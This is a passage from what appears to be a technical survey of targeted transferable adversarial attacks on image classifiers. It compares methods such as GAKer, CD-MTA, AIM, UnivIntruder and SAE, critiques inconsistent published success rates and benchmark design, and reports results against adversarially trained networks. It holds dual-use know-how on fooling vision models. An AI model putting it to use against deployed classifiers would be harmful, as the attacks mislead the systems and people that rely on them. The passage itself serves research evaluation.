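An attacker who knows all the classes beforehand has better options. The paper compares training times when ImageNet's classes arrive in five groups of 200. GAKer trains once, which takes 132 hours on one graphics processor. C-GSP and ESMA need a new generator for each group, which takes 370 hours in total for C-GSP and 680 for ESMA. If every group did as well as the first, the five C-GSP generators would reach 56% on ResNet-152 and the five ESMA generators 83%. One GAKer generator would reach about 35% over all 1,000 classes, including the 200 known ones. Per-image optimisation can also aim at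 any class for which the surrogate has a logit, and SU reached 83% with the same surrogate and victim. GAKer is therefore most useful when new targets keep appearing and the attacker can neither retrain nor spend several seconds on each image.

### Which classes and images to train on

GAKer rarely succeeded in targeting unknown classes when it was trained on only 10 or 50 classes. With 500 training classes, its white-box success rate on a fixed set of 500 unknown classes was 49.45%. *Any Target Can be Offense* uses 200 training classes because adding more increased training time without much improvement.

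A greedy search picks the 200 classes for variety. It represents each class by the average features of its images, starts with a random class, and repeatedly adds the class with the lowest average cosine similarity to those already chosen. Compared with a random choice, this raised transfer success from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 by 16.52 percentage points. However, the comparison measured success on the known classes, so the two selections were tested on different targets. Distinctive classes may be easier targets, as in Yang and colleagues' comparison of similar and varied groups. A better test of the search would train a generator on each selection and then aim both at the same unknown classes.

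Image quality also had a large effect. Training on the 325 images per class with the lowest classification loss worked much better than training on the 325 with the highest. GAKer was tested with 1 to 1,300 images per class and did best with 325. Since the images are sorted by loss, larger sets also include worse images, so this result doesn't show that variety within a class stops helping after 325.

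### CD-MTA: keeping the position of features

GAKer reduces the target image to a single list of features, which describes what the image contains but has no width or height. Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025) argue in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries* that a generator should also be given the features' locations. They call their method CD-MTA (Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Attack).

CD-MTA passes the photograph and the target image through the same trainable encoder, which turns each into 256 maps of 56 by 56 values. Its feature injection module then inserts the target's maps z_t into the photograph's maps z_s by computing

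γ(z_t)·(z_s − μ)/σ + β(z_t).

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the photograph's features at each position, so the fraction puts the features on a standard scale. Convolutional layers calculate γ and β from the target's maps. Both vary by position, so a wheel in the lower left of the target image can affect the lower left of the photograph. The module repeats this several times before a decoder turns the result into a perturbation.

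The losses don't depend on class labels either. The main one is

1 − cos(f_l(x′), f_l(x_t)),

where f_l gives the surrogate's features at a middle layer, with maps of 14 by 14 values. A single photograph of a dog is normally a poor standard for other images of dogs, since its head may be in a different place. CD-MTA can use this comparison because the perturbation copies the layout of the target image as well. A second loss makes the generator's own encoder respond similarly to x′ and x_t. It has a tenth of the weight. On ImageNet it changed success on convolutional victims by about three points at most, but on a dataset of car models it raised success on one victim from 6.1% to 15.6%.

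When Gonçalves and colleagues trained CD-MTA on different layers of ResNet-50, the attack transferred best to unknown ImageNet classes with the 14-by-14 feature maps. Earlier layers did worse, probably because they don't distinguish objects well enough. The last feature maps and the logits also did worse, which the researchers attribute to features that are too specific to the surrogate's own classes.

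They trained on the same 200 classes as GAKer and tested on the other 800, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Victim, unknown classes | CGNC | GAKer | CD-MTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, white-box | 2.45% | 41.69% | 63.31% |
| ResNet-152 | 1.66% | 23.05% | 56.90% |
| EfficientNet | 1.03% | 13.40% | 48.17% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.09% | 23.80% | 34.64% |
| VGG-19 | 1.84% | 26.02% | 33.40% |
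| GoogleNet | 1.14% | 11.49% | 18.86% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.42% | 5.85% | 7.04% |

CD-MTA more than doubles GAKer's transfer to ResNet-152 but hardly improves on it for Inception-v3. CGNC's text embeddings help a little with new classes, since its rates are 4 to 25 times the 0.1% baseline, but those rates are still far too low to be useful.

CD-MTA took 72.5 hours to train, compared with 205 for GAKer and 277 for CGNC on the same type of graphics processor. According to the paper, all three used 65,000 image pairs per pass. However, each pass took 19 times as long for CGNC as for CD-MTA, and the full ImageNet training set is larger than 65,000 images by about the same factor. CGNC's passes may therefore have used more images, in which case the time saved over CGNC may be smaller than it looks.

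### Falling back on familiar classes

A generator given a target class it wasn't trained on might push the image towards one of its training classes instead. To test for this, Gonçalves and colleagues made 40,000 examples aimed only at untrained classes and examined those that the victim model misclassified. With random noise, 17% to 19% of the wrong labels belonged to the 200 training classes. The share was 36% to 40% for CGNC, 26% to 35% for GAKer and 16% to 19% for CD-MTA. The researchers conclude that CD-MTA shows no overfitting to its training classes.

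That may be slightly too generous to CD-MTA. If the misclassified images include successful attacks, a method that often hits its unknown target will automatically have a lower share of known labels. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, CD-MTA succeeded on about 32% of images on average. Excluding successes would raise its share of known labels from 16% to about 24%, and GAKer's from 35% to about 42%. CD-MTA would still have much less of this bias than GAKer, but it may have some.

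### What the surrogate already knows

Gonçalves and colleagues also object to how researchers usually test transfer. The surrogate and the victim have normally learned from the same dataset, so the attacker has in effect used the victim's training data, a problem they call data leakage. It affects even some attacks whose papers describe them as working across datasets. CD-AP, for example, can train its generator on paintings, but the loss still comes from a surrogate trained on the same ImageNet photographs as the victim. An attacker who wants to fool a private medical classifier would usually have no such surrogate.

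The same problem means that "unknown class" overstates how new these targets are. In GAKer, the generator was not trained on the 800 unknown classes, but the feature extractor was trained on labelled photographs of all 1,000, so it already separates pictures of an unknown class from those of other classes. Gonçalves and colleagues think this largely explains GAKer's success on these targets.

CD-MTA doesn't use the surrogate during the attack, but in its ImageNet test, the surrogate that guided its training had also learned all 1,000 classes. A stricter test would use a surrogate trained only on the 200 known classes.

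### Datasets with other labels

Gonçalves and colleagues come closer to this by attacking victim models trained on different datasets. The generator and surrogate are still trained only on ImageNet, and the attacker supplies one image of the target class from the new dataset. The table uses ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and its rates for birds, aircraft and cars are averages over three victims.

| Victim's dataset | Classes | Uniform guessing | CGNC | GAKer | CD-MTA |
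|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011, bird species | 200 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 9.4% |
| Stanford Cars, car models | 196 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 12.1% |
| FGVC Aircraft, aircraft types | 100 | 1% | 1.8% | 0.9% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 100 | 1% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 10 | 10% | 9.9% | 3.6% | 11.8% |
| STL-10, photographs | 10 | 10% | 10.2% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
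| SVHN, house numbers | 10 | 10% | 9.9% | 2.0% | 19.3% |

The datasets with many classes provide the best evidence for CD-MTA. Its success rate on birds is about 19 times the guessing rate, although the victim must distinguish between species that look very similar. GAKer almost always fails, which supports the view that it needs an extractor trained on the target classes. But CD-MTA still misses its target in nine out of ten attacks on the bird classifiers. ImageNet also contains birds, cars and aeroplanes, so the surrogate had already learned related features.

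On the ten-class datasets, a perturbation that makes the victim output the same label whatever the target scores 10% when the test averages over all ten targets. A perturbation that has no effect scores near zero, because most images keep their correct label. CGNC may therefore have scored higher than CD-MTA on STL-10 (10% against 6.7%) just because it changes more predictions, not because it aims better. Of these three datasets, CD-MTA clearly exceeds the guessing rate only on SVHN.

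When Gonçalves and colleagues trained CD-MTA on VGG-19, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 together, its average on birds, cars and aircraft rose from 14.7% with the best single surrogate to 19.1%. On the 800 ImageNet classes, it rose from 31.8% to 40.9%. GAKer can't easily use several surrogates because its generator is built around the features of one.

### One picture for a whole class

A generator that takes an image must work from one example of the class, and the example makes a difference. Li, Ma and Jiang (2025), in *AIM*, add a guiding image to an ordinary generator by resizing it to match each set of feature maps and computing, at several layers,

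(1 + a)·f + b.

Here f stands for the generator's features, and convolutional layers calculate a and b from the guiding image. As in CD-MTA, the adjustment can vary across the image.

For the target "great grey owl", randomly chosen guiding images gave an average success rate of 74.6% on seven convolutional networks. Two images that the researchers picked by hand as good representatives of the class gave 80.5% and 82.5%. Choosing the image with either the highest or the lowest CLIP score lowered the average to about 67%. A test that uses only carefully chosen images may therefore overstate how well an attack works with whatever image the attacker happens to find.

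AIM's results also support CD-MTA's use of middle layers. AIM trains with one loss on the surrogate's logits and another on its middle-layer features. Both losses pull the perturbed image towards the guiding image and away from the original. Across ten victim models, the average success rate was 16.5% with the logit loss alone, 42.1% with the feature loss alone and 61.5% with both.

With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, AIM averaged 78.9% on the seven convolutional networks, compared with 58.4% for TTP. Li and colleagues trained generators for only three ImageNet classes and tested them on those same classes. Their tests on other datasets were untargeted. AIM accepts any picture as a guide, but these results don't show whether a picture of a new class would work.

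### Replacing the surrogate with CLIP

An attacker without the victim's training data could also use a more general surrogate. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* uses CLIP as the surrogate in an attack called UnivIntruder. The attacker needs the victim's full list of class names and a set of public images, whose classes may be entirely different from the victim's.

Let E_I and E_T be CLIP's image and text encoders. For a public image x with label y, UnivIntruder computes the change caused by the perturbation δ and the change in text from y to each class name c:

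d_image = E_I(x + δ) − E_I(x),

d_c = E_T(c) − E_T(y).

It treats the cosine similarity between d_image and each d_c as a logit and minimises cross-entropy for the target. Using differences reduces the influence of features that all the public images share, such as a blue tint, because they appear in both E_I(x + δ) and E_I(x). Random rotations, shifts, rescaling and blank patches keep δ from depending on exact positions.

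The result is a universal pattern for one target. For ImageNet, the public images came from the larger ImageNet-21K collection, excluding the 1,000 classes that the victims recognise. The pattern for "hen" succeeded on an average of 67.1% of images across 23 ImageNet networks, with a best result of 85.1%. The paper also tested three earlier attacks with the same CLIP model as their surrogate, and the best of them averaged 28.2%. This suggests that UnivIntruder's success depends on how it uses CLIP as well as on CLIP itself.

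These rates are for a budget of 32/255, twice the usual one. On CIFAR-10, halving the budget lowered success from 96.3% to 71.1%. The main ImageNet test also used only one target, "hen". The CIFAR-10 tests included five more targets, which averaged between 90% and 98% success at the larger budget. The evidence that UnivIntruder works for any named class is therefore much stronger for CIFAR-10's ten classes than for ImageNet's 1,000.

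Covering 1,000 classes would also require 1,000 separate optimisations. Each takes 5,000 steps with 64 images, so the full set would process 320 million images, or about 250 passes through the ImageNet training set. If CLIP doesn't know a class name, four example images of the class can replace the text. The paper reports success rates above 90% in such cases.

### Attacking without knowing the labels

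Many developers download a pretrained encoder, which turns images into features, and train a small classifier on top of it for their own purposes. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, assume that the attacker has this encoder but doesn't know what the classifier is for. The attacker chooses a "threat image" x_t and trains a generator to minimise the average of

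2‖E(x′) − E(x_t)‖₂ + ‖x′ − x‖₂,

where E is the encoder. If the first distance reaches zero, any classifier that uses the encoder must give x′ the same label as x_t, whatever its classes are. The second term keeps the perturbation small.

This resembles GAKer's first loss, but the threat image stays fixed throughout training. The method doesn't need labels, but it requires training a separate generator for each new threat image. Lei and colleagues also found that GAKer's cosine distance was unreliable in their setting, with success rates ranging from 0% to 100%, whereas Euclidean distance worked for all the encoders in the comparison.

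The tests covered encoders from ten training methods, all pretrained on CIFAR-10. The attack's success rate was usually above 95%, but it averaged 60.8% when the generator had trained on CIFAR-10 and the classifier worked on ANIMALS10, a set of animal photographs. In most of these tests, the attacker had the victim's exact encoder. When the attacker's and victim's encoders came from different training methods, the success rate ranged from 3.6% to 99.9%.

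Every classifier in the experiments had ten classes, so the results are weak evidence about classifiers with a thousand. Identical features would give identical labels however many classes there are, but in practice the features match only approximately. An approximate match may be enough when the classes are as different as sheep and spiders, but not when they are as similar as two breeds of terrier.

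### When the classifier gains new classes

The victim's label set can also change after the attacker has made the perturbation. In class-incremental learning, a developer adds classes to an existing classifier in stages, often with little of the original training data. *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies whether a perturbation made for the first version of a classifier still works on later versions.

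There are two reasons an old example might fail once new classes are added. Each new class adds a logit that the target's logit has to exceed, so the example can fail even if all the old logits stay the same. Training on the new classes also changes the network's features, and with them the direction in which an image must move to reach the target. Liu and colleagues emphasise this second effect, which they call domain drift. Their success rates combine the two effects. Checking whether the target still has the highest logit among the old classes would help separate them.

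The classifiers started with ten classes and gained ten at a time until they had 100. The attacker had the first version, and the target was always one of the original ten classes. In one example, the success of several existing attacks fell sharply after only 30 new classes were added to a ResNet-32.

The proposed method, SAE, produces a universal pattern by adding a classification loss on the first version of the victim to UnivIntruder's comparison of CLIP directions. CLIP's description of the target stays the same when the victim changes, while the loss on the first version keeps the pattern effective on the actual network. SAE also discards public images that already resemble the target. For instance, a photograph labelled "bicycle" may also show a road, which would interfere with the search for a pattern that represents "road".

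The table gives success rates averaged over all ten stages, nine ways of updating the classifier and ten targets. The budget was 32/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Per-image attack with momentum | 21.6% | 20.8% |
| GAKer | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| CGNC | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| AIM | 19.3% | 2.3% |
| UnivIntruder | 32.5% | 2.1% |
| SAE | 50.1% | 29.7% |

Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 31.28 percentage points, but this compares SAE with the mean of six other attacks, some of which hardly worked. SAE beat the best of them by 17.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.9 on ImageNet-100.

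The GAKer and CGNC results show almost nothing about the effect of adding classes. An attack that always succeeded at the first stage and never afterwards would average 10% over the ten stages, so GAKer's 0.6% average means that it succeeded at most about 6% of the time at the first stage, before the classifier gained any classes. The momentum attack is a better example of a perturbation that works at first and then loses its effect. SAE's average falls from about 40% to 35.5% when the first stage is left out.

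Most of SAE's improvement comes from combining CLIP with the first version of the victim. On CIFAR-100, this raised the average from 21.6% to 42.8%, and filtering and varying the public images added another seven points. Results still vary widely by target. Over five update methods, SAE averaged 87.2% for "bicycle" and 18.2% for "cloud". According to the paper's text, the average is above 50% for every target, but in its table five of the ten are below that.

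SAE also assumes that the attacker knows every class name, including those of classes the developer hasn't added yet. This may matter less than it seems, because the CLIP loss uses only the average embedding of the non-target names, which a few wrong guesses would barely change. Testing SAE with only the original ten names would show how much it depends on knowing the rest.

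## Why the published success rates cannot simply be compared

Yang and colleagues report four success rates for the same method (C-GSP), surrogate (Inception-v3) and victim (VGG-16), and the highest is three times the lowest. The 26.6% rate comes from the test with 1,000 assigned targets and 20 generators, and the 45.0% rate from the eight-class test with one generator. The other two rates, 61.9% and 81.9%, come from appendix tests of the perturbation budget and the training data, for which the paper doesn't give the target classes.

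Results from different papers are even harder to compare, because the images, surrogates and budgets often differ too. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) argues that the lack of a standard framework may have biased earlier assessments. It reviews more than a hundred transfer attacks and tests each category under the same settings, listed in the last row of the table.

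| Test | Targets and images | Largest change | Surrogate | What the average covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-GSP, eight-class test | 8 fixed classes, 1,000 images each | 16/255 per value | Inception-v3 or ResNet-152 | 6 undefended victims, without the surrogate |
| TTP | 10 classes, 49,950 images each | 16/255 per value | VGG19-BN, DenseNet-121 or ResNet-50 | Each victim separately |
| GAKer | 200 known and 800 unknown classes | 16/255 per value | ResNet-50 | Each victim separately |
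| C-GSP, 1,000-class test | One assigned target for each of 1,000 images | 16/255 per value | Inception-v3 | 6 undefended victims, without the surrogate |
| MAN | 10 random targets for each of 5,000 images | Root-mean-square change of 10/255 | VGG or ResNet | Each victim separately |
| UnivIntruder | "Hen" only | 32/255 per value | CLIP | 23 ImageNet networks, without the surrogate |
| Wang and colleagues | One assigned target for each of 1,000 images | 16/255 per value | ResNet-50 | The surrogate, 7 undefended victims and 5 defences |

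Some success rates cannot be compared because the attacks had different limits on how much they could change the image. When Fang and colleagues lowered the budget from 16/255 to 12/255 and then 8/255, CGNC's success from ResNet-152 to VGG-16 fell from 63.4% to 46.3% and then 21.5%. A rate measured at 32/255 is therefore a poor guide to the rate at the usual 16/255. MAN instead limits the root-mean-square change to 10 levels. The usual budget allows a root-mean-square change of up to 16 levels, reached when every value moves by the full 16, so MAN's limit permits only 39% of the largest squared change possible under the usual budget. But MAN can move single values by more than 16 levels, so neither limit is always stricter.

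### The choice of targets

CGNC's published average covers eight standard targets, and its success rate varies widely among them. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, its average success rate across six victim models was 46.0% for "barometer" and 75.6% for "rock python". The easiest targets with either surrogate were the python and the sea lion, the only animals among the eight.

Eight classes are also a small sample of ImageNet's 1,000. If they were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for CGNC's average success rate over all 1,000 would be about 58% ± 9 points with ResNet-152 and 53% ± 7 points with Inception-v3. Testing more images would hardly narrow these intervals, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of targets. Differences between two methods are more reliable than these averages when both methods use the same eight classes, since an easy target usually helps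 both.

The eight classes include "swing" but no dogs or other canines, which make up 13% of ImageNet. In one of the untargeted attacks in *Almost for Free*, a fifth of the successful examples were classified as "swing". CGNC's success rate for "swing" was close to its average, so including that class probably did not inflate its result, but this might not hold for another method or victim model.

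Adding victims doesn't make up for having few targets, because the same targets can be hard on every network. In the CIFAR-100 tests of *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, "bicycle" was the easiest of five targets on every network, "cup" the fourth easiest and "road" the hardest. On ImageNet, the paper singles out "labrador" as a difficult target. This may be partly because ImageNet has many similar breeds, so a perturbation that adds enough dog-like features to change the label may still lead the victim to predict a different retriever.

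It can be hard to make a classifier predict a target class that resembles many other classes. It is usually easy when the target resembles the image's true class, as Zhao and colleagues found when they chose targets by their rank in the model's predictions. A test that draws targets from each image's top predictions will therefore give much higher success rates than one with random targets, because a random choice among the 999 wrong classes picks one of the ten most likely only about 1% of the time.

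Resemblance between an image's class and the target matters less when the target is fixed, because it helps on only some of the images. Suppose the target is a breed of dog and the test has the same number of images from every class. About 13% of the images then show another canine. If the attack succeeded on 90% of those and 40% of the rest, the average would be 46%, six points above the rate for the unrelated images.

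*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), which studies ways to fine-tune per-image attacks, avoids the problem by reporting results separately for random targets and for the most difficult ones.

### Surrogates, training data and combined methods

Changing the surrogate can reverse the ranking of two methods as well as raise or lower both scores. *Dynamic Generative Targeted Attacks With Pattern Injection* (2023), which introduced DGTA-PI, compares five generators, using three surrogates and the eight standard targets. The averages below exclude the score on the surrogate itself.

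| Surrogate | GAP | CD-AP | TTP | C-GSP | DGTA-PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 36.2% | 45.1% | 31.1% | 51.1% | 52.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 35.1% | 40.7% | 60.1% | 47.0% | 65.4% |
| VGG-16 | 4.8% | 7.6% | 22.5% | 13.2% | 25.8% |

C-GSP's success rate is 20 points higher than TTP's when the surrogate is Inception-v3, but 13 points lower when it is ResNet-152. Even GAP, the oldest method in the table, does better than TTP with Inception-v3. A paper that used only one of these surrogates could therefore correctly report either C-GSP or TTP as the better method, depending on which surrogate it used.

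The amount of training data can have a similar effect. Fang and colleagues trained both CGNC and C-GSP on different fractions of ImageNet, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. CGNC's average success rate was 37.9% with a quarter of the images, 45.8% with half and 58.4% with all of them. C-GSP averaged 40.5% with all of the images, which is higher than CGNC's average with a quarter of them.

Researchers also combine attacks with other techniques, and the best attack on its own may not be the best in combination. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* crafted images with five per-image attacks on ResNet-50 and tested them on four transformers. Without fine-tuning, SU had the highest average success rate, at 12.8%. With the paper's fine-tuning method, a margin-based loss reached 16.2%, while SU came third at 14.1%.

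Including the surrogate in an average can also change which attack ranks higher. Wang and colleagues report averages of 10.8% for SU and 8.7% for IDAA, an attack that mixes parts of adversarial images. Both averages include the surrogate, on which SU reached 100% and IDAA 34.3%. Over the other 12 networks, IDAA averages 6.6% and SU 3.4%.

### Two sets of figures for C-GSP

Published comparisons of C-GSP and CGNC report different results for C-GSP. Yang et al. and Fang et al. both give its results on the eight-class test, with 1,000 images, a budget of 16/255 and Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The DenseNet results may not be directly comparable, because Yang et al. tested DenseNet-201, whereas Fang et al. label their column DenseNet-121.

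| Victim | C-GSP, from Yang and colleagues | C-GSP, from Fang and colleagues | CGNC, from Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 66.9% | 46.58% | 59.43% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 66.6% | 36.74% | 48.06% |
| ResNet-152 | 41.6% | 41.60% | 42.48% |
| DenseNet | 46.4% | 46.40% | 62.98% |
| GoogleNet | 40.0% | 40.00% | 51.33% |
| VGG-16 | 45.0% | 45.00% | 52.54% |
| Average | 51.1% | 42.7% | 52.8% |

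Four of the six C-GSP scores are identical in both papers, and the other two are 20 and 30 points lower in the later one. CGNC's average lead over C-GSP is 10.08 points on Fang and colleagues' figures and about 1.7 on the original ones. C-GSP scores higher than CGNC on both Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2 when the original figures are used.

The published C-GSP scores for the same two victims also differ when the surrogate is ResNet-152. The DGTA-PI paper, whose C-GSP averages match those of Yang and colleagues, lists 47.6% and 45.1%, while Fang and colleagues list 33.33% and 20.28%. The other four scores again agree. CGNC's average lead over C-GSP is 17.9 points with the lower scores and 11.4 with the higher ones.

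Fang and colleagues do not explain the difference in their text or appendix. Yang and colleagues round to one decimal, and the four matching scores all end in zero in the later table. The two lower scores have a nonzero second decimal, like most of CGNC's scores. This would fit a row that combines four published figures with two new measurements, but the tables are not enough to confirm it.

The lower scores seem repeatable. Fang and colleagues also ran both methods on all 50,000 validation images, where C-GSP reached 45.3% on Inception-v4 and 36.0% on Inception-ResNet-v2. However, C-GSP's white-box success on Inception-v3 was 84.3% in this larger test, while both papers report 93.4% for the smaller one. CGNC's white-box rate hardly changed, from 96.0% to 96.6%, so the larger set was probably not much harder. Fang and colleagues may have tested a weaker C-GSP generator than the one used for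 the original figures. Differences in training or in the victim models' weights could also lower the scores, and the published tables don't contain enough information to tell which explanation is right.

One C-GSP score also appears under two different DenseNet models. Fang and colleagues state in their abstract that CGNC improves transfer from ResNet-152 to DenseNet-121 by 21.46 percentage points. This is the difference between CGNC's 85.66% and C-GSP's 64.20%, but Yang and colleagues report the 64.20% for DenseNet-201. The DGTA-PI paper had already listed that score under DenseNet-121 a year earlier, so the label did not originate with CGNC.

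Another of Fang and colleagues' tests suggests that the label matters. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, they report a success rate of 46.40% for C-GSP on DenseNet-121, but between 49.4% and 53.4% on the same model when the images were JPEG-compressed. Compression should weaken an attack, as it did for CGNC.

Correcting the label would still leave CGNC ahead. On DenseNet-201, CGNC scored 82.69% in a separate test, 18.5 points above C-GSP's published score. On DenseNet-121, where Fang and colleagues ran both methods on 50,000 images, the gap was 24.1 points.

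As a rough check, on the three other victims for which the network and the score match in both papers, CGNC leads by an average of 6.6 points with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and 17.9 with ResNet-152. CGNC is clearly better with ResNet-152, whichever figures one uses. With Inception-v3, the evidence supports a lead of two to ten points.

TTP, like C-GSP, has conflicting published scores. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and eight targets, TTP averages 46.0% on six victims in Yang and colleagues' paper and 31.1% in the DGTA-PI paper. DGTA-PI's lead over TTP is 6.8 points using the first figure and 21.6 using the second. The two papers may not have used the same eight target classes for TTP, and they name different DenseNets as the victim.

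### What a test of many classes would need

Someone who claims that an attack works for 1,000 classes should report a success rate for each class. Tests with one image per target, such as C-GSP's 1,000-class test, can't measure those rates.

Using 100 images for each of the 1,000 classes would measure each class's success rate with a standard error of at most five percentage points. The 100,000 attacks would take about 25 minutes with C-GSP, at 15 milliseconds each, and four and a half days with 300-step optimisation, at 3.9 seconds each. Testing every class is therefore practical for a trained generator.

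The report should give the overall mean of the per-class success rates, their spread, and the average for, say, the worst 100 classes. Any individual class identified as the worst needs a second test on new images, because its low rate may be due to chance. If 1,000 classes each had a true rate of 50% and were tested with 100 attempts each, the lowest measured rate would usually be around 34%. Even a class with no successes in 100 attempts could have a true rate of up to about 3%.

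Comparisons of how many targets a generator can handle often change the test targets along with the number of training targets. Researchers could instead train the generator on 10, 100 and 1,000 classes and test it each time on the same ten. The number of training images per class should stay the same, so that the effects of shorter training aren't mistaken for limited capacity.

The reported training compute should include every network the attack needs for the full set of classes, including a shared generator and any fine-tuning. The number of passes through the data is not enough for a comparison, because one pass can cover 13,000 images in one paper and 1.28 million in another. Hours on the same hardware are easier to compare, but papers should report the number of training images with them.

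All the methods should use the same surrogates, preferably at least two with different designs, and the same pretrained weights. The comparison should also include per-image attacks, because they can already target any class without training. It should report success rates on the surrogate separately from transfer success rates.

Known and unknown classes also need separate averages. GAKer's combined average of about 35% on ResNet-152 describes neither group well, and a larger share of known classes would raise it even if the generator were no better.

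### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues' benchmark meets some of these requirements. It uses the same images, assigned targets and budget for every attack, and it tests most of them with the same surrogate. It lists the score on each network, so readers can recalculate the averages without the surrogate. But it has only one image per assigned target, too few to measure success for individual classes. Its section on targeted generators includes TTP, M3D and SIM but leaves out MAN, C-GSP, CGNC and GAKer, so the benchmark can't show how success changes with the number of classes a generator covers.

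Its results also differ from earlier ones, even with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the same type of victim. The ODI attack renders the image on 3D objects.

| Attack and victim | Earlier result | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Logit, VGG-16 | 62.7% (Zhao and colleagues) | 22.8% |
| Logit, Inception-v3 | 9.1% (Zeng and colleagues) | 19.4% |
| ODI, Inception-v3 | 66.9% (Wei and colleagues) | 28.9% |
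| SU, Inception-v3 | 14.95% (*Any Target Can be Offense*) | 2.8% |
| CFM, Inception-v3 | 41.4% (Zeng and colleagues) | 46.9% |

This is probably partly because Wang and colleagues test attacks from each category alone, usually with momentum as the base, while Zhao and colleagues added input diversity and gradient smoothing to the logit loss. Testing one idea at a time shows what it contributes, but an attacker would use the strongest combination. This difference can't explain why the logit attack did better on Inception-v3 in the benchmark. The attack's white-box success rate there is also surprisingly low, at 57.2% on ResNet-50, compared with 95.7% on ResNet-152 and 99.6% on Inception-v3 in Fang and colleagues' tables. The benchmark's settings may not have suited this attack.

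Published success rates may also count different things, even within one paper. Wang and colleagues give one formula for the success rate, which counts any wrong label as a success. Most of their targeted results are far too low to have been calculated that way. On an adversarially trained network, for example, all but one of the targeted attacks based on input changes or new losses reached at most 0.2%. The exception, OPS, reached 45.2%, which is in the range of their untargeted results on that network. The OPS results may count any wrong label, in which case their average of 37.7% isn't comparable with the averages for the other attacks.

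The benchmark does show the value of including methods that were not designed for targeted attacks. L2T, which Wang and colleagues class as untargeted, had the highest average success rate of the input-based attacks, at 56.6%. "Everywhere", the best of those designed for targets, averaged 41.3%, and L2T did at least as well on all 13 networks. L2T is an exception, since Wang and colleagues write that input-based attacks designed for targets generally do better than untargeted ones adapted to the same purpose.

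## Results against defended and newer models

Most of the success rates so far are for ordinary, undefended convolutional networks. A defender can train the network differently or filter its input images. Several papers test many-target generators against such defences, usually with the same eight target classes, and some also test newer kinds of model.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to a network's training images and keeps their correct labels. It looks for the network weights that minimise the average, over labelled images (x, y), of

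max J(x + δ, y), taken over every δ within the budget.

This formula doesn't include a target class, so the defender doesn't have to train against each target separately. A network that kept the correct label under every allowed perturbation would resist all 999 targeted attacks on an image. In practice, nobody can compute the maximum exactly, so the defender uses an attack to approximate it. The network may then learn to resist only the perturbations that this attack finds. Kurakin and colleagues saw this when they trained on single-step examples. Attacks that used repeated steps still reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

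Ensemble adversarial training also uses adversarial examples made on other, fixed networks, which should make transfer harder. Yang and colleagues tested two versions of Inception-v3 and one Inception-ResNet-v2, all trained this way. They used the usual eight targets and allowed perturbations of up to 16/255.

| Surrogate and attack | Six ordinary victims, average | Three defended victims, range |
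|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, logit attack per image | 3.2% | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| Inception-v3, CD-AP | 45.1% | 1.2% to 2.2% |
| Inception-v3, CD-AP smoothed after training | 22.6% | 4.5% to 5.8% |
| Inception-v3, C-GSP | 51.1% | 32.2% to 39.7% |
| ResNet-152, logit attack per image | 8.9% | 0.4% to 1.1% |
| ResNet-152, CD-AP | 40.7% | 12.0% to 15.7% |
| ResNet-152, CD-AP smoothed after training | 11.8% | 4.9% to 6.4% |
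| ResNet-152, C-GSP | 47.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, CD-AP almost stopped working on the defended networks, while C-GSP kept about 70% of its success. Yang and colleagues attribute much of this to smoothing the perturbations during training. CD-AP failed less completely with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, possibly because the defended networks were trained on adversarial examples made on an ordinary Inception-v3 and so best resisted attacks that exploit that network's weaknesses.

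The defended networks still made many mistakes under attacks that rarely produced the chosen class. In a separate untargeted test, C-GSP and the smoothed version of CD-AP were almost equally effective, raising the error rate of one defended Inception-v3 by 43.0 and 42.7 percentage points respectively. Their targeted success rates on the same network, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, were much further apart, at 37.2% and 5.8%.

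*Any Target Can be Offense* tests far more targets, using C-GSP and GAKer generators that each cover 200 classes, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. C-GSP succeeded 24.1% of the time on an ordinary Inception-v3 and 24.9% to 29.2% of the time on three adversarially trained versions. GAKer succeeded 34.3% of the time on the ordinary version and 23.7% to 35.7% on the adversarially trained ones. For unknown classes, GAKer's rates were 5.9% and 3.4% to 6.0%, respectively. Adversarial training therefore gave Inception-v3 little protection against perturbations made with ResNet-50, and none against those from C-GSP.

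Per-image attacks have done much worse, including nearly all of those in Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark. These low rates measure only transfer, and an attacker with the defended network's weights might still make it predict the target class.

### What counts as a robust network

Fang and colleagues tested CGNC on six networks with "robust" training, and Chen and colleagues later used the same six to test Dual-Flow. Only two of the six were trained on adversarial examples. The other four are ResNet-50s trained on altered images. Three of these were trained on images with changed textures, and one of the three was then fine-tuned on further data. The fourth was trained with AugMix, which mixes several distorted copies of an image. Such training mainly helps a network handle unusual textures or ordinary image damage, rather than deliberate attacks.

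The published averages combine all six. The next table separates them. The figures for ordinary victims come from the same two papers.

| Surrogate and attack | Six ordinary victims | Two adversarially trained networks | Four ResNet-50s trained on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, SU per image | 4.3% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| Inception-v3, C-GSP | 42.7% | 19.2% | 26.8% |
| Inception-v3, CGNC | 52.8% | 23.5% | 31.2% |
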